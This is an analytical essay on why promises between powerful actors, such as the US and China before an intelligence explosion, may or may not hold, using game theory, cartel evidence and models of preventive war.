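# Promises that are hard to enforce: how to judge agreements between powerful actors during rapid technological growth

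## What makes a promise enforceable, and why growth matters

A promise is enforceable when something besides the promiser's good will makes keeping it the better choice. Between two citizens, this is usually a court. Goetz and Scott (1980), in *Enforcing Promises*, a study of American contract law, start from the common definition of a contract as a promise that the law will enforce. They point out that many promises don't meet this definition, however solemnly people make them. A pledge to give someone a present is one example. Hardly any promise between the United States and China meets it either, because no court could compel either country to comply. States still sign treaties and keep many of them, so something other than a court must sometimes give them a reason to do so.

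Third-party enforcement means that a court, state or other outside power makes the parties keep an agreement or penalizes them for breaking it. A self-enforcing agreement needs no outside power because, at every point, each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it. For example, drivers would mostly keep to the same side of the road even without police. Many promises have neither kind of support and depend on the character or mood of whoever made them.

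It can be hard to tell which sort of promise has been made. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports a statement by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in November 2026. He said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, even where AI takes part in the decision, and that the two countries' competition over AI would not affect the agreement. But no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's word for AI). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would look like or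 how they would apply.

No third party enforces the promise about human control. Whether it enforces itself depends on what each army would gain by leaving the human out. Commanders lose nothing by keeping the promise if they fear their machines' mistakes more than they value the machines' speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. An army with that aim may one day find that human control slows it down.

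An unenforceable promise can also do harm. Goetz and Scott treat a promise as information about the future that the recipient acts on. In their example, A has $100 to spend over two periods and plans to spend $50 in each. B then promises A another $50 in the second period, so A expects to have $150 and raises spending in the first period to $75. If B pays, A has benefited from knowing early. But if B doesn't pay, A has only $25 left for the second period and would have been better off without the promise. A state that scraps weapons because a rival promised to scrap its own takes the same kind of risk, with higher stakes.

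### Why a deal that everyone wants can fail

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes considered two people with no government over them who make a bargain now and are to perform it later. Whoever performs first "has no assurance the other will perform after", and may be giving an advantage to an enemy. Hobbes concluded that any reasonable suspicion makes such a bargain void, unless a common power has enough force to compel both of them to perform. As he put it, "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He thought that kings always live without such a power over them, and so keep guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours.

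Hobbes's account leaves a little room for promises to hold without a sovereign, though readers usually take him to rule this out. He thought the strength of any bond came from fear of some evil consequence of breaking it, and retaliation by a rival can be such a consequence. His argument also assumes that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or in alliance with others. A technology that gave one party lasting superiority would end that equality and leave the weaker party with little to threaten the stronger one with.

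In the following century David Hume described the same problem with two farmers. One farmer's corn ripens today and his neighbour's tomorrow, and both would profit by working together on both days. In an invented example, a harvest brings in 10 sacks with help and 6 without, and a day of helping takes effort worth 2 sacks. Each farmer ends with 8 if both help and 6 if neither does. But if the neighbour helps today, the first farmer will already have his 10 sacks tomorrow, and helping in return would only bring him down to 8. The neighbour can work this out today, so he stays at home and both end with 6.

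A party's temptation is the one-time gain it would make by breaking the agreement now. For the first farmer, this is the 2 sacks he would save. The farmers face a commitment problem, in which a deal that all parties want fails because at least one of them would later have reason to break it, and the others know this. Neither farmer has lied or misjudged the other. If they expected to share many harvests, the deal could hold, because a farmer who broke it would lose the other's later help.

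To escape the problem in a single round, the first farmer would have to bind himself in advance. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or brings a penalty. The commitment is credible when others believe the party will follow through. Hammond and colleagues mention the hypothesis that Germany's worry about Russia's rising power was a major cause of the First World War, because Russia could not credibly promise not to expand later. They also warn that the ability to bind oneself helps extortionists. A ransomware gang makes more money if its victims are sure they will get their data back once they pay.

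Deals also fail for other reasons, which call for different remedies. Two parties may not know each other's strength or aims, so one holds out for terms the other will never grant. Hammond and colleagues treat such private information as a separate source of conflict, and disclosure or inspection can reduce it. Or the parties may know all the relevant facts but be unable to agree on shares, perhaps because what they want is hard to divide, like a holy city. A mediator or a side payment might help. A rough test is to imagine that both sides know everything and have already settled on a division they like. If the deal would still collapse because one of them will later be able to take more, the problem is commitment, and neither more facts nor a fairer split will fix it. Real negotiations tend to involve all three problems to some degree.

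### Two powers and an uncertain prize

Rapid growth makes the farmers' difficulty much larger. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a small example that lets us work through the numbers. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

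In the paper's example, two great powers, the United States and China, each hold 10 units of resources. They are approaching an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities grow far faster than before. If they make no deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to get its way against all rivals and stay ahead. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser will fall to 1. Each thinks it has a 50% chance of winning. They could agree now to split the 10,000 units equally, whoever wins.

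Counted in units, this agreement adds nothing. The gamble yields 5,000.5 units on average and the split yields 5,000. Its whole attraction lies in removing risk. Forethought assumes that each power cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. This is logarithmic utility. In base-10 logarithms, 1 unit scores 0, 10 units score 1, 100 units score 2 and 10,000 units score 4. The gamble therefore scores

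0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2

and a score of 2 is what a sure 100 units would give. Half of the prize, 5,000 units, scores about 3.7. So each power would take any guaranteed amount above 100 units in preference to the race, and the even split offers fifty times that. Together the two need only 200 units to be satisfied. The other 9,800 are the surplus, the gain from making a deal at all, and the powers can divide it as they like.

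The calculation changes as one side pulls ahead. If a power's chance of winning is *p*, its gamble scores 4*p* and is worth 10^(4*p*) units to it, while its rival's gamble is worth 10^(4(1 − *p*)). A power prefers half of the prize only while 4*p* is at most 3.7, or *p* is at most about 0.925. The same limit applies to the rival, so an even split appeals to both only while each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. Forethought's figures for the surplus, and the minimum demands behind them, are as follows:

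| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the rival would accept | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

At 99%, some deal is still possible in theory. The leader wants at least 91% of everything, and the rival would settle for little more than the single unit it expects to be left with.

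Waiting for more information therefore reduces the surplus the parties can expect from a deal. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short summary of the paper, compares the situation to insuring a house against lightning, which is no longer possible once lightning has struck. The mathematical argument holds even if the odds don't start level. Two rational parties with the same information cannot expect their shared estimate to drift in a known direction, because they would already have moved it there. News can push it either way, but the surplus falls more when the odds become more lopsided than it rises when they become less so. Suppose that the leader's chance is 80% today, which gives a surplus of about 8,409 units, and that next year's news will move it to 70% or 90% with equal probability. The surplus would then be about 9,353 or 6,016, an average of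 about 7,685, so a year's delay lowers the expected surplus by some 700 units. The leader may still prefer to wait, since waiting improves its position more than its rival's, but Forethought argues that the rival can offer it a larger share for signing now and leave both better off.

How far this applies to real governments depends on assumptions that a negotiator should check. A government that valued every unit equally would gain nothing by splitting at even odds. The parties must also agree on the odds. If each privately believed it had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and no division could satisfy both. That would be an information problem, which better knowledge of each other's strength could fix. The calculation also assumes that the loser actually receives its 5,000.

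### When the winner is known

That last assumption is the weakest. Once one power has won, it can hand over 5,000 units or keep all 10,000, and no higher authority can force it to share. Reputational damage and the threat of sanctions ordinarily give states reason to honour treaties, but Forethought concedes that neither would matter to a state that could secure a decisive strategic advantage by reneging. One reader of Forethought's summary replied that history is full of stronger parties breaking their deals.

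On the logarithmic scale, the winner has little to gain from a breach. Keeping everything scores 4 and sharing scores 3.7, so the winner gains 0.3 by a breach, while the other party loses its entire 3.7. A party that saw even an 8% risk of its breach failing and leaving it with 1 unit would do better to keep its word. This is the same 92% limit as before, expressed as a risk of failure. An even split could therefore enforce itself as long as neither power was nearly certain of getting away with a breach, but a power with a decisive strategic advantage is, by definition, certain.

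The other side can see all this before it signs. If it is sure that the winner will break the promise, the deal is worth the same 100 units as the gamble. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the winner, whichever power that is, will keep the promise, the deal scores 0.5 × 3.7 + 0.5 × 2, or 2.85, which is worth about 707 units. So a doubtful promise can still be worth having, and Forethought makes the same point about deals that might fall apart. But the figure of 707 holds only if signing doesn't change each power's chance of winning. If one power slows its research because it trusts the deal, while the other quietly continues, the trusting power's chance of winning might drop from 50% to 10%. It would then be in the position of the party that performs first in Hobbes's bargain. Its gamble would be worth 2.5 units, so it would have been better off with no deal.

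Growth raises both the value of the promise and the gain from breaking it. If the prize were 100 units, the gamble would be worth 10 and the even split 50, five times as much. With a prize of a million units, the gamble is worth 1,000 and the split 500,000, or 500 times as much. The extra units a winner could keep by cheating also rise, from 50 to 500,000. Meanwhile, the penalties the parties can threaten when they sign are limited to the wealth they have then. Sanctions that destroyed all 10 units a power owns today would ruin it this year, but they would hardly matter compared with an extra 5,000 units later.

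Forethought is nonetheless more hopeful than not that such a deal could hold, through growth that the two powers keep in balance, AI systems that act as enforcers, or some mixture of the two, and it admits that the mechanisms would be largely untested when the parties first had to rely on them. That hope is hard to assess in general. For a particular promise, the assessment comes down to five questions:

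1. What would each party gain by breaking the promise at the moment when breaking it pays best, and how does that compare with what it expects from continued cooperation?
2. How fast will power shift, meaning how soon could one party obtain by force or by acting alone what it now needs the others for?
3. Would verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping the agreement, reveal a breach while the others could still do something about it?
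4. What would the breaker lose, including any bond (something of value that a party loses if it breaks its promise), and would that loss still hurt once it had won?
5. Will the terms still fit a future that nobody could foresee at signing, given that any such agreement is an incomplete contract, one that does not say what each party owes in every situation that may arise?

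## Comparing the gain from breaking a promise with the value of future cooperation

According to Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), a party that nobody can force to keep its promise will end the relationship if, and only if, its gain from stopping now exceeds the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing. In a later chapter with the same title, Telser (1987) adds that the parties themselves have to judge whether anyone has broken the terms, and that the injured party's only remedy is to end the agreement. Nobody awards damages or decides whether a breach was deliberate. So unless a party that breaks the agreement has also put up a bond or has a reputation to lose, the most it can lose is the future of the relationship.

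### Putting numbers on the comparison

Let *T* be the temptation, and let *g* be how much more a party gets from each year of cooperation than it would get without the agreement. The discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the party values a benefit next year compared with the same benefit today. At δ = 0.9, a benefit of 10 next year is worth 9 today, and the same benefit in two years is worth 8.1.

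A party that breaks the agreement pockets *T* and gives up *g* in every later year. The value today of all that future cooperation, *V*, is

*V* = δ*g* + δ²*g* + δ³*g* + … = δ*g* / (1 − δ)

The endless sum has this short form because a year from now the party will have the same series ahead of it again. So *V* = δ(*g* + *V*), and solving for *V* gives the result. The promise holds as long as

*T* ≤ δ*g* / (1 − δ)

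Suppose cooperation is worth *g* = 4 a year to each of two parties, the temptation to break the promise is *T* = 20, and the discount factor is δ = 0.9. Future cooperation is then worth 0.9 × 4 / 0.1 = 36, which is more than 20, so the promise holds. It would hold for any discount factor down to *T* / (*T* + *g*), which here is 20/24, or about 0.83. A party with a discount factor of 0.8 would value future cooperation at only 16 and would break the promise.

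The condition has to be met for each party separately. Suppose the two parties' yearly gains are 2 and 6 instead of 4 and 4. The party that gains 2 values future cooperation at 18 and breaks the agreement, while the other values it at 54 and has plenty of reason to stay. If the second party pays the first 1 unit a year, the values become 27 and 45, and both stay. The payment raises the payer's gain from breaking the agreement from 20 to 21, since it could also keep this year's unit, but 45 is still well above that.

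Payments like this are promises too, and the same limit applies to them. Economists study such promises as relational contracts, which are informal agreements between, for example, a firm and its workers when no court could judge the quality of the work. Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, found that self-enforcement limits how much pay the parties can promise each other. An employer who owes a bonus of 40 gains 40 by not paying it, so if the relationship is worth only 36 to the employer, workers have no reason to expect the bonus. In the earlier example of two powers who agreed to split 10,000 units, the winner owes 5,000. For the winner to have a reason to pay, the loser's future cooperation would have to be worth at least 5,000 units to it at that moment.

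### What growth changes

Suppose there is also a 15% chance each year that power shifts so far that one side no longer needs the other's help or fears its retaliation, and that cooperation then ends. Next year's benefit is now worth 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 of today's, and the value of future cooperation falls from 36 to about 13. The gain from breaking the promise is still 20, so the promise fails even though neither side has become less patient. It could hold if the yearly chance of such a shift were no more than about 7%.

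Growth may also make cooperation more valuable. If the yearly gain rises by 10% a year, each year counts for 0.765 × 1.1, or about 0.84, of the one before, and the value of future cooperation recovers to about 21, just enough for the promise to hold again. In general, δ(1 − *h*)(1 + *r*) replaces δ in the sum, where *h* is the yearly chance that one side pulls decisively ahead and *r* is the growth rate of the gain.

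| Situation | Factor from one year to the next | Value of future cooperation | Temptation | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable relationship | 0.90 | 36 | 20 | Yes |
| 15% yearly chance that one side gets away | 0.77 | 13 | 20 | No |
| The same, with the gain growing by 10% a year | 0.84 | 21 | 20 | Barely |
| The same, with a larger temptation | 0.84 | 21 | 30 | No |
| Gain growing by 10% a year, and neither side can get away | 0.99 | 396 | 20 | Yes |

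The gain from breaking a promise might rise to 30 units because a breach makes the breaker more likely to be the side that pulls ahead. If pulling ahead is worth 200 units more than falling behind, and a breach raises the chance of it by 5 percentage points, the breach is worth another 10 units. Anything a party would win or lose whether or not it kept its word doesn't affect the comparison.

Rapid growth alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a promise will hold. If the temptation and the yearly gain grow at the same rate, the comparison doesn't change. The promise gets weaker when the temptation grows faster than the gain, or when growth makes it more likely that someone gets away. As the last row of the table shows, 10% growth adds about 8 units to the value of the future when there is a risk of someone getting away, compared with 360 when there isn't.

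I would not rely much on the 396, though, because it depends on the growth continuing forever, and at 12% the sum would have no limit. Counting only the first ten years gives about 38.

### Why a short boom strains an agreement

A short boom raises the immediate gain from breaking a promise but adds little to the value of future cooperation. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) shows this for firms that keep prices high through an unspoken understanding.

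To match the earlier example, suppose six firms each earn 4 a year at the high price. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for a year and earns almost 24, a gain of almost 20. The others then cut their prices to cost permanently, so nobody profits after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, future cooperation is worth 36 to each firm, which is more than the gain from undercutting, so the high price holds. If demand then doubles for one year, each firm earns 8 that year and could gain almost 40 by undercutting, while future cooperation, which depends on ordinary demand, is still worth about 36.

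The firms can still cooperate by lowering the price until each earns 7.2, because undercutting then gains only 5 × 7.2 = 36. Rotemberg and Saloner also considered cruder arrangements, in which firms can choose only between the full high price and open competition. These collapse whenever demand is high. That makes future cooperation worth less to the firms, so they have less to lose by cheating and can cooperate in fewer situations.

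As evidence, Rotemberg and Saloner point to price wars among American railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, which happened when demand was high, and to cement prices, which tended to fall when the economy was strong. They were disputing the common view that price wars break out in recessions, though they conceded that one could build a model in which that happens.

Bagwell and Staiger (1988), in *A Theory of Managed Trade*, applied the same reasoning to tariffs. A large importer can gain from a tariff at its partner's expense, and the gain grows with the volume of trade. In their model, two countries keep tariffs low because each threatens to return permanently to high tariffs if the other cheats. They can sustain free trade up to a critical volume. Above it, both countries raise tariffs together, which reduces trade and so the temptation to cheat. Bagwell and Staiger interpret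 the export limits and other special protection of the post-war decades as helping governments maintain the wider agreement. A partner that asks for temporary relief during a trade surge may therefore be trying to preserve the agreement.

Both models assume that a boom this year does not help predict next year's demand, which may not be true of technological growth. *Collusion Over the Business Cycle* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1997) lets growth persist. It finds that if fast growth tends to follow fast growth, firms can sustain prices in booms that are at least as high as in recessions, but if growth tends to reverse, booms again push prices down. In the example of the six firms, a permanent doubling of demand would raise the gain from cheating to 40 and the value of future cooperation to 72, so the high price would hold. *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (Haltiwanger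 and Harrington) also lets expectations change over the cycle, and finds that the gain from cheating is still greatest in booms. Persistent growth therefore helps only if the parties expect to keep sharing it. If they expect the boom to end in one side's victory, they have more to gain from breaking the promise and less time in which to benefit from cooperating.

### When everyone knows the last round

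Suppose two rivals agree to cooperate until a date they both know, and expect nothing from each other afterwards. In the final year they have no future cooperation to lose, so both break the agreement. In the year before, each knows the other will break it next year regardless, so again they have nothing to lose. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier year, back to the day of signing.

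*Time Flies*, by Cheikbossian, Meloso and Sekeris, gives an example in which each player earns 4 a round if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, and a player who cheats a cooperating partner earns 5. In an endless game, cooperation can hold if the discount factor is above 1/4. The formula *T* / (*T* + *g*) gives the same threshold, with a temptation *T* of 1 and a gain *g* of 3 per round. If the players know which round is the last, cooperation cannot hold at any discount factor. If nobody knows, it can hold again, and the discount factor can then stand for the chance of another round.

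Cooperation can be much harder to sustain when both sides know when it will end. With a yearly gain of 4 and a 7% chance each year that cooperation ends, it lasts about 14 years on average, and its future value is about 20.5, just enough to outweigh a gain of 20 from breaking the promise. If both sides knew for certain that cooperation would end in 14 years, strict backward induction implies that it would collapse at once. Even for a party that naively trusted its partner until the end, the remaining gains would exceed 20 only if at least eight years were left.

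A forecast can have the same effect as an expiry date. In the third row of the table above, the promise barely holds at a temptation of 20. If both parties know that the temptation will rise to 30 next year, they also know that the promise will fail then, so the value of 21 from future cooperation disappears and the promise fails today. Two governments would be in this position if they became convinced that one of them would dominate by a certain year, and the weaker one might even consider attacking first. Forethought describes a related danger in fixed-term deals about AI, where each side may race for the strongest position in the next negotiation as the expiry date approaches, and the original deal may unravel. An agreement that renews each year unless someone objects avoids a fixed expiry date, but it doesn't prevent the problem caused by a power shift that everyone expects.

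### Evidence from experiments and cartels

Economists have tested these ideas with the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They imitate a relationship with no known end by letting chance decide after each round whether the same pair plays another. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared such games with games of fixed length. The prospect of further rounds significantly reduced defection, and its effect was close to what the theory predicts.

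Experience also affects whether people cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2007), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had people play many such games. Cooperation declined as players learned when the gains from future cooperation were too small to support it. When the gains were large enough, cooperation sometimes rose with experience, but not always. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in the review *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many experiments and confirmed that cooperation is more likely when the gains are large enough to support it, though this doesn't guarantee that most people will cooperate.

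One reason is that a party can't be sure what the other will do. Suppose that a party which keeps its promise while the other breaks it in the first year loses 20. Suppose also that the other party will either break the agreement at once or keep it for as long as its partner does. Keeping the promise with a faithful partner is better than breaking it by *V* − *T*, and keeping it with a cheat is worse by 20. The party should therefore keep its word only if it thinks the chance of a faithful partner is at least

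20 / (20 + *V* − *T*)

This is about 56% in the stable relationship, where *V* is 36 and *T* is 20, and about 94% in the growing one, where *V* is about 21. Few rivals trust each other that much, so a promise that only just passes Telser's test is a poor one to rely on.

Cartels involve higher stakes and last longer than experiments. Since they are illegal in most places, their members can't ask a court to enforce them. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed a wide range of studies and found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many broke up within a year and many others lasted far longer. Brazil's record is similar. *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?* covers all 120 cartels that the country's competition authority punished between 1999 and 2022. They lasted four years on average, but about a fifth ended within three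 months and the longest lasted around twenty years. Zhou, in *Evaluating Leniency*, gives an average of eight years for a sample of international cartels from the 1990s.

If cartels ended at random after an average of five years, each would have a 20% chance of ending in any given year. At a discount factor of 0.9, future cooperation would be worth about 2.6 times its yearly gain, compared with 9 times without that risk. But because cartels fall into a short-lived group and a sturdier one, the five-year average is a poor guide to any single agreement. An agreement that has survived its first year or two probably belongs to the sturdier group.

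These figures are biased because researchers mostly know about the cartels that authorities caught. Some of those cartels would have continued if nobody had caught them, and other cartels may have stayed hidden because they worked well.

Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, separated the cartels that authorities shut down from those that collapsed because of cheating, quarrels or new competitors. Retaliation against suspected cheats made this second kind of collapse significantly more likely. In the models, a sufficient threat never has to be carried out, so actual punishment is a sign that something has already gone wrong. The article also found that changes in individual firms' discount rates, in contrast to market interest rates, affected how long cartels lasted. A partner's own financial or political trouble may therefore be a better warning sign than the state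 of the economy that it will break a promise.

### A long future also makes parties bargain harder

When states care more about the future, an agreement between them is easier to enforce but can take longer to reach, sometimes much longer, as the political scientist James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). States have to settle the terms of an agreement before they can keep it, and the more they care about the future, the more they can gain by holding out for better terms.

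The running example shows how strong this effect is. Suppose cooperation yields 8 a year in total, and the parties are arguing over who gets 5 and who gets 3. A party can accept 3 a year starting now, or hold out for a year and receive nothing meanwhile. After that year, it gets 5 a year if the other has given in, and otherwise accepts 3 a year. At a discount factor of 0.9, accepting now is worth 30. Holding out is worth 27 plus 18 times the chance that the other gives in, so it is better to hold out if that chance is above one in six. At a discount factor below 0.6, a party would accept at once even if it were certain the other would give in after a year.

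If both parties reason this way, neither signs. Growth makes the dispute worse if today's shares determine how a much larger total will be divided. Rapid growth also makes delay more harmful, since the surplus from a deal shrinks as one side becomes much more likely to prevail. The parties can limit the dispute by agreeing now on matters where the shares are easy to settle and leaving the rest for later, but they will then have to bargain again when one side may be stronger.

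Fearon's objection also implies that a long deadlock over shares can be a sign that both sides expect the agreement to last. If they thought it would collapse within a year, they would have little reason to fight over the terms.

### Rivals that grow in step

Forethought proposes that the two powers keep the condition satisfied throughout an intelligence explosion by growing in proportion, so that their relative strength stays roughly where it was when they signed. If one grows too fast or tries to seize a larger share, the other retaliates. This replaces one enormous promise, to share the prize at the end, with a long series of smaller ones. Proportional growth is meant to keep the temptation small and the chance that either power pulls away from the other close to zero. Growth raises the value of future cooperation most when that chance is close to zero.

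The proposal has three requirements. Each side must have a good enough view of the other's resources and strategic capabilities. Growth must be balanced so that no single breach can be decisive. And both sides must be patient enough to care about later cooperation.

Forethought worries most about the observation requirement, since a power might build the decisive technology in secret. Inspection can help to some extent, but how good it must be depends on how fast the parties are growing. Suppose the agreement allows growth of 10% a year and one side secretly manages 20%. After a year it is about 9% ahead, and the other side has time to respond. If the agreed pace is a doubling each year and the cheating side quadruples instead, it is twice as strong as its rival after a year. To keep the lead at 9%, the rival would have to notice and respond within about six weeks.

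The balance between attack and defence determines whether a lead of 9%, or of 100%, is decisive. A power that falls behind still has some protection if its weapons can destroy its rival's. Forethought suggests that rivals might deliberately stay vulnerable to each other, with each keeping some means of disabling the other's capabilities. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty worked on this principle. It limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, which kept both countries vulnerable and made defection less attractive. But the vulnerability has to survive technological change, and a party that finds a way to protect itself gains more from a breach than before.

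The proposal relies on small punishments for small breaches, but the record of cartels suggests that agreements tend not to last when members actually punish one another. This is only a correlation, and cheating may have caused both the punishments and the collapses. States may also do better than cartels if they agree beforehand on what counts as a breach and how large a response is allowed.

The discount factor that matters is that of whoever is in charge when the temptation arises. A leader who expects to lose office soon may value a gain next year at 0.7 of the same gain this year. Even with a yearly gain of 4 that grows by 10% and no chance of anyone getting away, future cooperation would be worth only about 13 to that leader, who would therefore break the promise for an immediate gain of 20. A successor might be more patient, but the other side has to plan for the least patient government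 it is likely to face.

Growing in step also requires the faster party to give up more. If one power could grow by 30% a year alone and the agreement holds it to 10%, it gives up 20 percentage points of growth every year, and its net gain from cooperation may be small or negative. The slower power can compensate it, as in the example of the yearly payment, but only up to what cooperation is worth to the slower power. If the gap between the rates at which the two would grow alone is wide enough, no such payment will satisfy both.

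## Judging whether power will shift too fast

A party that expects to fall behind can break an agreement by force while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this a preventive war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as one. Such wars are puzzling because fighting destroys lives and wealth, so some division of what is at stake would always leave both sides better off than fighting would. Fearon explains them as a commitment problem, in which the rising side cannot credibly promise to respect that division once it has become stronger. War can therefore break out even when both sides know all the facts.

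### Why waiting can be worse than fighting

Suppose a rising and a declining party dispute a prize that yields 1 a year. At a discount factor of 0.9, the prize is worth 10 in total, counting this year. A war gives the winner the whole prize for good and costs each side 1. Each has a 50% chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth

0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4

to each of them. A war would leave them with 8 between them, and peace with 10.

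The most that the rising party can hand over this year is the whole year's yield of 1. Next year it will be stronger, and it will offer only enough to stop the other side from fighting then. If the declining party's chance of winning next year is *q*, that is 10*q* − 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9 × (10*q* − 1) = 0.1 + 9*q*

The declining party fights if the most it can get by waiting is less than 4, which happens when *q*, its later chance of winning, is below about 43%. If it expects its chance to fall to 45%, it can wait. If it expects a fall to 30%, waiting is worth at most 2.8, so it attacks.

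Splitting the prize evenly forever would give each side 5, which both would prefer to war. But once the rising party has a 70% chance of winning, it can get 6 by fighting, and it knows the other side would settle for 2. Its promise to keep sharing equally fails for the same reason as the first farmer's promise to help with tomorrow's harvest.

Fearon stresses that the declining party fears the peace it will have to accept later, not necessarily an attack. His example is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have gained great influence over the price of oil, even though it would not have invaded the United States. Fearon also notes that the declining party has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, the rising party would have no reason to demand them, and nobody would need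 to fight this year.

The higher a declining party's chance is today, the smaller the drop it can tolerate. If its chance today is *p*, it can accept a fall of up to (1.1 − *p*)/9 in a year. That is 10 percentage points for a party with a 20% chance, 6.7 points at 50% and 2.2 points at 90%. A dominant party already expects to get nearly everything, so receiving the whole prize for a year would do little to compensate it for its decline.

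Patience makes the problem worse. At a discount factor of 0.8, a party with a 50% chance could accept a fall of 17.5 points in a year. At 0.95, it could accept less than 3, because one year's payment is small compared with all the later years of bad terms. A long future gave both parties a reason to keep their word in the previous section, but it can have the opposite effect when power is about to shift.

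### Spreading the decline over several years

The same fall from 50% to 30% need not cause a war if it takes four years:

| Year | Chance of winning now | Chance next year | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 4.0 | 4.15 |
| 2 | 45% | 40% | 3.5 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 40% | 35% | 3.0 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 35% | 30% | 2.5 | 2.80 |
| 5 and after | 30% | 30% | 2.0 | 2.80 |

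Waiting is better in every row. Three years would also be enough, but two would not. Someone judging an agreement therefore needs to know when power will shift as well as how much.

While power is shifting, the rising side still has to make large concessions to keep the declining side from fighting. It has to let the declining side have 0.85 of the prize in the first year, then 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 in the next three. From the fifth year on, 0.20 is enough. A draft that promised the declining side half every year would give it too little while it can still fight and would rely on the rising side's generosity afterwards, even though it would look fairer.

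The rising party may not have that much to give. If it can transfer only 0.7 of the prize in the first year, the declining party fights unless its chance of winning next year is at least 47%. Borrowing would let the rising party pay now out of later income, but the lender would then have to rely on the rising party's promise to repay.

The 43% limit also assumes that the rising party makes the offers and so keeps everything the two save by avoiding war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) lets the declining party make the offers instead. War then follows when the power shift in one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side receives what it could get by fighting. The surplus here is 10 − 8 = 2. With the same costs of war, the declining party can tolerate a fall to about 23% before it prefers to fight. Real negotiations probably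 divide the savings between these extremes, so the model gives a range for the limit, from 23% to 43%. If a forecast falls within that range, the model does not determine whether war follows.

Spreading the decline over time doesn't always prevent war. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) analyses shifts that last any number of periods and finds that slow but persistent ones can also cause war, sometimes after a delay. In the running example, suppose the declining party makes the offers and its chance of winning falls from 50% to 36%, then 22%, then 7%. No single step is large enough to cause a war. But after three years the rising party will be able to get 8.3 by fighting, which is worth about 6.05 today. That leaves the declining party at most 3.95 if peace lasts, slightly less than the 4 it gets by attacking at once. A negotiator should therefore check where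 a gradual shift ends as well as how large each step is.

### Temporary strength and sudden jumps

The same problem can arise when one party is strong only briefly. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell, 2004) finds it in earlier models of coups, civil wars and party politics. In one of them, a poor majority governs and a rich elite can afford a coup only during an economic crisis. The majority would like to buy off the elite by promising several years of low taxes. But once the crisis ends, the elite can no longer threaten a coup, and the majority has an incentive to raise taxes. Expecting this, the elite stages a coup during the crisis. A country that controls the supply of AI chips might reason the same way if its customers were about to learn to make their own. It might cut them off while that would be most effective, even if they promised to cooperate later.

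Powell also treats the advantage of striking first as a power shift, because a party that decides to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike. If whichever side attacks first in the running example wins with a probability above 60%, each could get more than 5 by attacking, and no division of 10 could satisfy both. Fearon doubts that this alone causes many wars. European leaders in 1914 thought that striking first brought large advantages, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks such advantages are more likely to shrink the set of acceptable deals and make other disputes harder to settle. His argument is weaker for a new kind of weapon, because nobody has lived in peace with it yet.

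A concession can itself shift power. Powell mentions Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967 as territory that would strengthen whoever held it in the next dispute. If each small concession changes the balance only slightly, the parties can go on bargaining without a war. The danger is a concession that shifts the balance sharply, such as giving up a mountain pass. The shift has to be large before war is certain. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, for example, the concession must raise the recipient's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. In an agreement about AI, a shipment of chips might be a small concession and a copy of the most advanced model a very large one, depending on what the recipient could already do.

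### Evidence from a laboratory and from wars

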